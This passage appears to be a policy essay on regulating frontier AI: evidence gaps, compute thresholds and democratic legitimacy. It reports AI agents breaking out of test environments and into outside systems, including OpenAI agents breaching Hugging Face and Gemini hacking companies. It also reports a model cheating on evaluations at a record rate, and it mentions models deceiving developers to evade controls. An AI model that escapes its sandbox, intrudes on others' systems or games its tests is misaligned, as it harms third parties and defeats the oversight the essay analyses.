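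Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, though he also said that the details were commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But a government inspector could read the details without publishing them, so his argument doesn't justify withholding them from regulators.

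METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

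The gap between 1.97 and two matters because companies write thresholds into their safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic set the threshold, made the measurements and wrote the public account, and people who read only that account could not have known how close the result was.

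METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It depends on them mainly for access. If a company dislikes a report, it can offer less access next time, and METR can't force it to offer more.

### A trial that was out of date when it appeared

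Careful tests take time, and the models change in the meantime. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what the researchers call the largest and longest trial of whether AI helps beginners do complex biology in a real laboratory. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence.

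The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at one of the three tasks, growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial found "no significant difference", but it was too small for an official to conclude that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that chance could easily hide a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with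 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

It appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is 1.8. At the four-month rate, the factor reaches about fifteen by December 2026, nearly sixteen months after the trial.

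Multiplying the 5.2% by 2.8 doesn't show that nearly 15% of novices would succeed with the models of February 2026, because the 2.8 measures the increase in the length of tasks AI can do by itself, mostly in software. The trial measured what beginners could do by hand after asking AI for advice. A model with a horizon 2.8 times as long might give better advice on choosing materials, which the models of 2025 often got wrong, but beginners would still have to do the lab work themselves. People who used AI more during the trial were also no more successful at growing cells, so better models might not help much unless beginners get better at using them.

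The result might not be the same today. Newer models might make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and people have had more practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. We would need another trial to find out, and there would be newer models by the time it was published. The treatment changed even during this trial, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and participants could switch to it.

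Companies can use the delay between testing and publication to dismiss unwelcome results. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its testers information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT" and that its safeguards had improved considerably since then. That may be true, but a company that releases a model every few months can say the same about almost any careful study. The reply would be more convincing if the company let the same testers repeat the study on the new model.

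### Where the laws draw the line

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by basing their triggers on computing power. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. A modern chip might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, and at that rate 100,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10^26.

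Computing power has advantages as a trigger for rules. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and nobody has to decide what counts as cheating. It also tracks capability fairly well when the differences are large, since a model trained with a thousand times more computing power than another of the same age will almost certainly be more capable. In the EU, passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model is highly capable, which the company can contest. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, including test results and the number of users.

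The threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. It would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the threshold in California and New York, though still above the EU's. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

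METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this problem occurs in practice. METR was confident that the faster progress since October 2025 did not come from training computation growing faster. It estimated that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. A regulator who watched only computing power could have missed that acceleration.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features specific to OpenAI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores came from the same trained model, so a law based on the number of training operations would treat the two systems as identical.

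California and New York also set a revenue threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and in California smaller developers of frontier models have a shorter list of duties. This protects start-ups, but revenue depends on how well a company sells AI and is a poor guide to what its models can do. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing while it works on the next one. It would escape the fuller duties even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. A company with $600 million in sales and a mediocre model just over the computing threshold would have to meet them all.

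A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover the models behind Anthropic's acceleration, which the company was using internally but had not released. California's law partly deals with this by requiring large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state. But the companies write both the assessments and the summaries, so the problem of relying on the developer remains.

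The thresholds are most defensible as a way to decide whom to examine, and they work badly as a measure of danger. A tax office may audit everyone who earns above a certain amount without assuming they are all cheating, but it then has to look at their accounts. Similarly, when a model crosses a computing threshold, testers need enough access to find out what it can do.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

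If the evidence is late, incomplete and partly secret, governments can wait for better evidence or act on what they have. Rules made too early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society unprepared for a danger that arrives suddenly. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025.

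Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about delaying regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. It also points out that people used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay action and protect industry in the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

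The comparison with tobacco is fair as a warning about motives, but it is weaker on evidence of harm. By 1965 doctors could count deaths from lung cancer, whereas nobody can count deaths from an AI that escaped human control. The comparison is stronger on who holds the evidence. Tobacco companies kept what they knew about their products from the public, and Anthropic has redacted most of what METR found most useful. Even if its reasons were good, a high standard of proof favours companies that can decide which evidence other people see.

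In July 2025, 20 scholars, including the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, argued in Science that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help to produce evidence (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*). They want policymakers to treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to get evidence faster. In its summary of the paper, the research institute Stanford HAI adds that governments could help scientists to reach a consensus, even on what remains uncertain.

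The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also want evidence, and say regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and deliberate about AI risks. They list 15 ways for governments to do this, and find that the United States, China, the EU and several other governments could adopt more of them. People who doubt that AI is dangerous can support mandatory incident reporting as readily as people who fear it, because the reports might prove either group right.

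They would still disagree about what to do until the evidence comes in. The strongest case for acting on incomplete evidence is that a rule can be worth its cost even when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is more than 0.4% a year. A legislator who refuses to act until experts agree that the disaster is likely would reject the rule even if that chance were 5% a year, when the rule's expected benefit would be more than twelve times its cost.

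The same arithmetic can count against a rule. If the tests catch fewer dangerous models than people hoped, and cut the risk by only a tenth, the chance of disaster has to exceed 2% before the rule is worth its cost. A model that behaves well only during tests might make the tests nearly worthless. So legislators need evidence about both the danger and whether a rule works, and supporters of regulation sometimes give less attention to whether it works. Rules that mainly produce evidence have an advantage because they are relatively cheap and make the next rule easier to judge.

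### From forecast to recorded event

One part of the argument was only a forecast until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only weeks before, METR had reported that Sol cheated at a record rate. METR treated the cheating mainly as a problem for its measurement, though it also listed cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies.

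The incident gave legislators a real example, rather than a thought experiment, of agents attacking outsiders in pursuit of a test score. But it doesn't settle how dangerous such agents are, because the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had reduced them because it believed the models were isolated from the internet. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that critics blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' poor security. Poor security and the agents' behaviour can both be to blame, but they suggest different rules. A security standard would help most if the main fault was a badly built test environment, but governments may also need rules on how companies train agents if the main problem is how the agents behave.

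We also can't tell from a recorded event how often such events happen. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations, or about one in every 47,000 runs. That is rare, but at that rate a company carrying out a million runs a year would expect about 21 incidents. The estimate is rough because few of the runs may have given a model any chance to reach the internet, and Anthropic could count only the incidents it found.

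Governments often heard about these incidents late. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Hugging Face detected an intruder itself and announced it about a week before OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

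OpenAI then published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but it did not ask the outside reviewers to examine those earlier weeks, which would matter most to a regulator who wanted to know whether the company could have prevented the break-in.

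Officials in Washington responded mostly by asking questions. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited warnings about existential risk (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. He said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

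At the hearing, Hawley proposed a rule that doesn't depend on measuring capability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his summary: "if you break it, you pay for it". Making companies liable for damage avoids most of the difficulties with thresholds, since a court can look at what an AI system did instead of predicting what it might do. The day before the hearing, a non-profit group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Liability is much less useful against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and no court could compensate people for extinction.

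California's duty to report incidents also applies only in narrow circumstances. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, and the models were being tested, although the test wasn't meant to make them escape. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a developer would have to report a similar break-in. Legislators probably had more dramatic failures in mind, but a law limited to those will miss smaller failures that could give warning of them.

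By early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" that could stop their systems during a breach. Independent evaluation and incident reports would do the most to improve the evidence, provided that evaluators could examine unreleased models and publish without the developer's approval. A kill switch would help only if someone noticed the breach in time to use it. In July, the company under attack announced the intrusion before the company that owned the agents did.

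## Can policy be legitimate when most citizens cannot check the evidence?

Most citizens will never read a system card, and a legislator who reads one still has to trust the people who ran the tests. Political philosophers disagree about what could make a law legitimate under these conditions. To see where they differ, suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would forbid companies to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law, until parliament votes to raise the limit. Supporters say that nobody knows how to control larger models. Opponents say that the limit would delay new medicines and let other countries take the lead, and hardly any voters can check either side's claims.

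### Why not leave it to the experts?

One answer is to let the people who understand AI decide. In *On Democracy* (1998), Robert Dahl calls government by experts "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and treats it as democracy's main rival. Its supporters can accept that everyone's interests count equally and still believe that a few people know best how to serve those interests. We already trust doctors and pilots with our lives, so perhaps we should trust AI researchers to set the limit.

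Dahl, an American political scientist, replies that a good doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides whether to have it. Experts, in the old saying he quotes, should be "on tap, not on top". Unlike doctors, governments can imprison people who disobey, and they have to choose between conflicting ends, such as protecting people from a possible disaster and finding cures for people who are already ill. Evidence can show how much of one we would lose by pursuing the other, but not how much we should be willing to lose.

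Dahl had earlier applied this argument to nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile, he argued that the people who planned American nuclear policy had no special competence in its moral questions, such as whether to destroy Soviet cities in retaliation, and that their work might even have dulled their moral sense. They also made practical mistakes. For example, they put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to one. Critics relying only on common sense had warned that this would happen.

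Dahl also borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, but most people preferred the first. When Kahneman and Tversky reworded the same choice, most people preferred the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

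A vote on limiting larger models could involve a similar choice. Suppose every expert agreed that the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people was 1% without the limit and 0.5% with it, but that the limit would delay medicines that could have saved 50,000 lives. The limit would then prevent 50,000 deaths on average (0.5% of 10 million), as many as the delay would cause. Even with the experts in agreement, parliament would still have to choose between a small chance of an enormous loss and a near certainty of a smaller one.

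Dahl thought prudence favoured democracy because he considered an imperfect dictatorship far worse than an imperfect democracy. Extinction would be worse than either, but that gives us no reason to expect guardians to avoid it more reliably than a parliament would. Many of the people who know most about training large models work for companies that sell them, so as guardians they would have a large financial interest in what they decided.

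Parliament can still let an agency of specialists enforce the limit or grant exemptions. It can take back power it has delegated, whereas Dahl's guardians would keep theirs unless someone overthrew them.

### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he argues that "I should rule" does not follow from "I know best" without a further premise. He calls inferring one from the other without that premise the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *expert/boss fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate, he used the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to argue against giving economists extra votes.

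Estlund argues that the missing premise has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, because it is supposed to justify forcing people to obey. He gives no weight to objections from someone who thinks his own race should rule the others, but he does count objections from people who are merely mistaken. He says that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

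Suppose that Ines, a safety researcher, knows that a model above the limit would kill everyone. Her neighbours have heard other prominent researchers call the danger negligible, so they can reasonably doubt whether to believe her. Her knowledge gives them an excellent reason to listen to her, but it doesn't entitle her to impose the limit. If the danger were negligible, a sceptic who knew this would have no right to strike the limit down either.

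Estlund holds that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure does better than chance. He thinks fairness alone is not enough to make democracy legitimate. If it were, parliament could toss a coin over the bill, since all citizens would then have equal influence on the result by having none. We would object because we expect votes to reflect some thought about the matter. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, where a jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent may not let him go, because a fair trial with a decent record of finding the truth has convicted him. In the same way, a company would have to obey the limit even if parliament had overestimated the danger.

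The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. He wrote that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had explained in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he did not rule out legitimate bosses and denied only that knowing best was enough to make someone one. Thomas Mulligan later objected that the test would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, not just government by experts.

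Mulligan's objection is serious here because a reasonable person could doubt that voters would do better than chance on a question about AI training. In the survey that asked Americans how a chatbot answers a question, 72% chose a wrong explanation. If such mistakes all pushed voters the same way, a referendum might do worse than a coin toss. Estlund's best reply is that democracy includes discussion as well as voting, and that a bad score on a quiz doesn't prove someone will decide badly. He points out that parents also do poorly when pollsters quiz them about raising children. But this reply makes the authority of the vote depend on the quality of the discussion.

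The comparison with juries has another weakness. A wrongly convicted prisoner can appeal, and parliament can repeal a limit that turns out to be unnecessary. If parliament rejected the limit and the result was extinction, nobody could correct the mistake. Estlund accepts that people do not have to obey every mistaken decision, though he does not say in this paper where the duty to obey ends. Parliament therefore has a reason to give more weight to errors it could not undo, though this doesn't show that Ines should rule.

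### Citizens choose the aims, experts advise on the means

Dahl admitted that democracies depend on experts and that this is hard to reconcile with political equality, but he set the problem aside. The philosopher Thomas Christiano takes it up in his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge. He thinks citizens remain "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims and how to trade them off. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims. This division of labor suits what each group knows, because people learn about their own values and interests in everyday life, but hardly anyone learns to evaluate an AI model that way.

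The bill on larger models divides roughly as follows.

| Question about the limit | Kind of question | Who can help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What could a model above the limit do? | Technical | People who train and test models |
| Could a company reach the same abilities with less computing power? | Technical | AI researchers and chip specialists |
| Could hospitals cope if someone used the model in an attack? | Technical | Nurses, doctors and security staff |
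| What chance of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research? | Political | Everyone |
| May a company expose people to a risk when they gain little from its product? | Political | Everyone |
| Is the evidence good enough to act on now? | Both | Everyone, with advice on how uncertain it is |

A legislator still needs some way to use technical answers she cannot check. Christiano relies first on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. A researcher explains her results to a policy analyst, who explains them to a legislator's staff, and the legislator explains them to voters. Each step loses some detail, but each person understands enough of the previous one's work to notice certain mistakes. Political parties and campaign groups help because their members share aims and have some reason to trust one another. Rival parties have experts with a motive to expose errors, and an expert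 who is caught making one may lose her reputation or her access to politicians.

If all this works, the experts act as a filter. Politicians may base a law on any theory that has substantial support among experts, even if they can't explain why it is better than its rivals, but not on one that experts have rejected. The filter would stop a legislator from basing a law on the claim that extra computing power has no effect on what a model can do. It would not settle whether larger models could escape control, because respected researchers give nearly every possible answer. Christiano thinks a layperson can justifiably take a side by counting experts only if almost all of them agree. Parliament could therefore pass or reject the bill without ignoring the science. This protects its right to decide, but it also means that experts constrain it least on whether larger models could escape control,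 which is the most important question.

The filter also works only if rival experts can see the evidence. An opposition party's adviser can't find the error in a test result that a company has kept secret, and a scientist who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it. When Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, it weakened the checking that Christiano's argument depends on. A limit can be legitimate even if citizens never inspect a model themselves, but only if people with different sympathies inspect it and argue about the results in public. Access for independent testers therefore affects a rule's legitimacy as well as its quality.

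Christiano adds that citizens should influence what experts study. A nurses' union might notice that every study of larger models measures whether AI can help an attacker, and none measures whether a hospital could treat the victims. The union could pay for a study of hospital treatment, which might change the experts' estimate of the harm.

### Are many minds better than a few?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012), arguing that, other things being equal, including more people makes decisions better as well as fairer. She reasons that groups benefit from cognitive diversity, meaning that their members see a problem differently and try different ways of solving it. She gives the example of the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion that brings out facts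 the others had overlooked and leads the jury to the right verdict, which none of them could have reached alone.

Her argument relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. One of their results is that the squared error of a group's average prediction equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the average squared distance between their guesses and the group's average. Suppose three people predict that a larger model will complete 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 40%. Their squared errors average 700, and the squared distances between their guesses and the group's average of 50% average 600. The difference is 100, the square of the group's 10-point error.

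Diversity doesn't help much when everyone makes the same kind of mistake. If the three had guessed 70%, 80% and 90%, their average would have been 40 points too high, and the small differences between them would have corrected almost none of that error. Landemore accepts that majority rule amplifies prejudices and errors that most people share. She thinks this is unlikely to produce terrible decisions in a free society whose voters have some basic competence and often disagree. That is less certain for AI, because most people have learned about it from similar chatbots and films.

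Hong and Page's other main result is more controversial. They argue that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers will beat a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) stresses how heavily Landemore's case depends on these studies. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises both the theorem and her use of it. Other critics object that Hong and Page set up their computer experiments in a way that favoured diversity, and that the results are weak evidence about real politics.

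An objection about values seems more damaging to the bill on larger models. A group can improve on its members' ideas only if those members recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. One citizen might think the best limit is the one that saves the most lives, while another thinks no company may risk other people's lives at all. They could talk for a week without agreeing on what makes one limit better than another.

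Landemore's argument is most convincing about consequences that specialists might overlook. Ten engineers may all forget that a rural hospital has one person looking after its computers, but a group that includes a rural nurse probably won't. The argument is much less convincing about whether 10^27 operations would produce a dangerous model, because combining the guesses of a hundred people who have no idea how to predict this does not produce a good forecast.

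### Who decides what the question is?

Collins and Evans asked who should take part in technical decisions. Leaving everything to certified experts invites public opposition, while letting everybody take part could make decisions impossible. They thought their colleagues in the social study of science had shown why participation should extend beyond scientists with degrees, but had given no reason to limit it. They called this gap "the problem of extension".

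Collins and Evans would draw the boundary around people with relevant experience. One of their examples is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their land. The scientists who advised the farmers paid too little attention to what they knew about local soils and how sheep graze. The farmers deserved a place in the technical discussion because they were experts on their own hills, not because they were members of the public. A shopkeeper in London had the same political rights but no comparable knowledge. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in this line of work, asks which rights and which kinds of expertise entitle a person to intervene in the "technical phase" of a public decision. Collins and Evans have since said that they oppose both excessive reliance on science and unlimited suspicion of experts.

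Applied to the bill, this would let self-taught testers and hospital security staff help estimate what a larger model could do and how much harm it might cause. Other citizens would not be entitled to change the estimate, but they would vote for the politicians who decide how to respond.

Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, both replied in 2003. Both argued, Jasanoff in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, that politics begins before the technical phase, when somebody decides what the experts should find out. If parliament asks whether a larger model would help a novice make a virus, the debate on the bill becomes a debate about biosecurity. A translator who has lost half her work to AI might have asked who needs a larger model. She would have no expertise on viruses, and by the time the experts reported, nobody would be considering her question.

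In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff names four things governments should examine when they can't predict what a technology will do: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the bill, this means asking what problem the limit is supposed to solve, who would suffer most if something went wrong, who would gain and lose from the limit, and how parliament would find out if it had made a mistake. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, she argues that governments can regain trust by letting more people help to frame policy questions, rather than by insisting on the authority of science.

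Collins and Evans reply, fairly, that framing belongs to politics, where they agree that everyone has a say. A parliament could largely satisfy both sides by consulting the public before it commissions technical work and again before it votes. But this order is hard to keep in practice. Testers may discover a danger that nobody asked about, and the public may then want to change the question. Collins and Evans also observe that politicians have to decide before scientists agree, so a legislature cannot wait for the technical work to finish.

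### A book talk at Harvard

Several of these arguments depend on what citizens would conclude if they had time to consider the evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a small attempt to find out. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might find human values easier to understand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

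About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

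Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event made newcomers more worried than experts. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers.

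Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. This is strong evidence that the audience's answers shifted upwards, but it has no bearing on whether the new answers were better. The experts may have resisted because they knew good objections, or because they had already heard the arguments and adjusted their estimates. The newcomers may have learned something important, or a fluent speaker may have impressed them.

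The audience also chose to come, so the results are a poor guide to other people's views. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 are very worried about AI. If 30% of them and 5% of the others attend a talk with an alarming title, the audience will contain 60 worried people and 40 others. A survey at the door would find that 60% were very worried, three times the share in the town. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

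Self-selection affects the change in opinion as well as the starting point, because people who choose to attend a talk may be readier to accept its argument than people who stay at home. About half of the attendees did not complete both surveys, and they may have reacted differently from those who did. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and no later survey to show whether the effect lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and the possibility that attendees felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

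### Panels chosen by lot

A mini-public avoids some of these problems. The organisers choose the members by lot, usually adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and education, and often pay them so that busy or uninterested people will also come. The members hear from experts who disagree, question them, discuss the subject in small groups and write recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a random sample before and after such discussions instead of asking for a joint text. Landemore cites Fishkin's work as evidence that deliberation makes people's opinions better informed. Landemore (2013) argues that random selection is also the best way to fill an assembly that is too small to include everyone, because it preserves the variety of viewpoints on which her case depends.

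A mini-public doesn't completely remove self-selection, because people can still refuse the invitation. But the organisers know whom they invited and can replace a young electrician who declines with another young electrician, which nobody did for the seats at Harvard.

Several mini-publics have already discussed AI. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members between them, considered what to do when an AI system could be either more accurate or better at explaining its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke. In recruitment and criminal justice, they cared at least as much about explanations. Britain's data protection regulator took part in the project and drew on the results in its guidance to organisations that use AI. The jurors had little to say about how to build such a system but were clear about what people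 want from one, as we would expect from Christiano's division of labour.

The largest of these exercises was a deliberative poll on AI chatbots, which Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like people, provided that users know they are talking to a machine. The method was more rigorous than the Harvard survey's, but Meta sells AI products and chose to ask how chatbots should behave. The poll did not cover whether companies should build more powerful models at all, and this is the kind of problem that Jasanoff and Wynne had in mind.

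Other citizen panels were closer to government. In Britain, eleven people chosen by lot formed the People's Panel on AI in November 2023. They followed public events around the Bletchley summit and made recommendations, but had no seat at the summit. In Belgium, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU, to say what they wanted from European AI policy. Their recommendations came too late to change the main text of the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, because EU negotiators had already reached political agreement on it in December 2023.

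### Can such panels influence a law on larger models?

Suppose parliament asks 100 people chosen by lot to consider the limit. The organisers could decide the result in advance by inviting three safety researchers and one nervous sceptic. They could reduce this risk by letting the bill's supporters and opponents each choose half of the witnesses, letting the members call others, and publishing everything the members read and hear. Equal numbers of witnesses can also mislead the members, by making a view that hardly any expert holds look as credible as its rival. Under a rough rule based on Christiano's filter, the organisers would invite advocates of every position with substantial support among experts and leave out the rest.

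Parliament could also ignore the panel, so it might promise beforehand to debate the recommendations, vote on them, and publish its reasons for any it rejects. It should probably not promise to obey them, because the other citizens did not choose these 100 people and can't vote them out. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss therefore applies to the panel as much as to the experts. The introductory chapter by Mansbridge and colleagues in *Deliberative Systems* argues that no single institution can do everything a democracy needs from public discussion. A panel can help legislators learn what people would want if they had thought about it, but legislators still have to answer to everyone else.

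Speed is the hardest problem. Recruiting and briefing 100 people and holding three weekends of meetings would take several months, and companies might release a dozen models in that time. A finding about what a particular model can do might be out of date before the panel reported. But members would mainly judge which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, and these judgements change more slowly. If they decide in March that faster medical research does not justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, a new model in June is unlikely to change their minds. It may change the experts' estimate of the chance, which parliament can then compare with the panel's judgement.

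Parliament could also impose the limit for six months and let it lapse unless legislators renewed it after hearing from the panel. Parliament would then not miss its chance to act while waiting for the panel, though companies would lose some time if the limit proved unnecessary. A standing panel, with some members replaced each year, would be faster than a new panel for each bill because it would not have to learn the basics every time.

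No panel could have met while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. An official would need the power to order a company to shut its agents down within hours, and would have to rely on whatever the engineers said at the time. Parliament could set a time limit on such orders in advance, and a panel could later review whether the official had used the power well.
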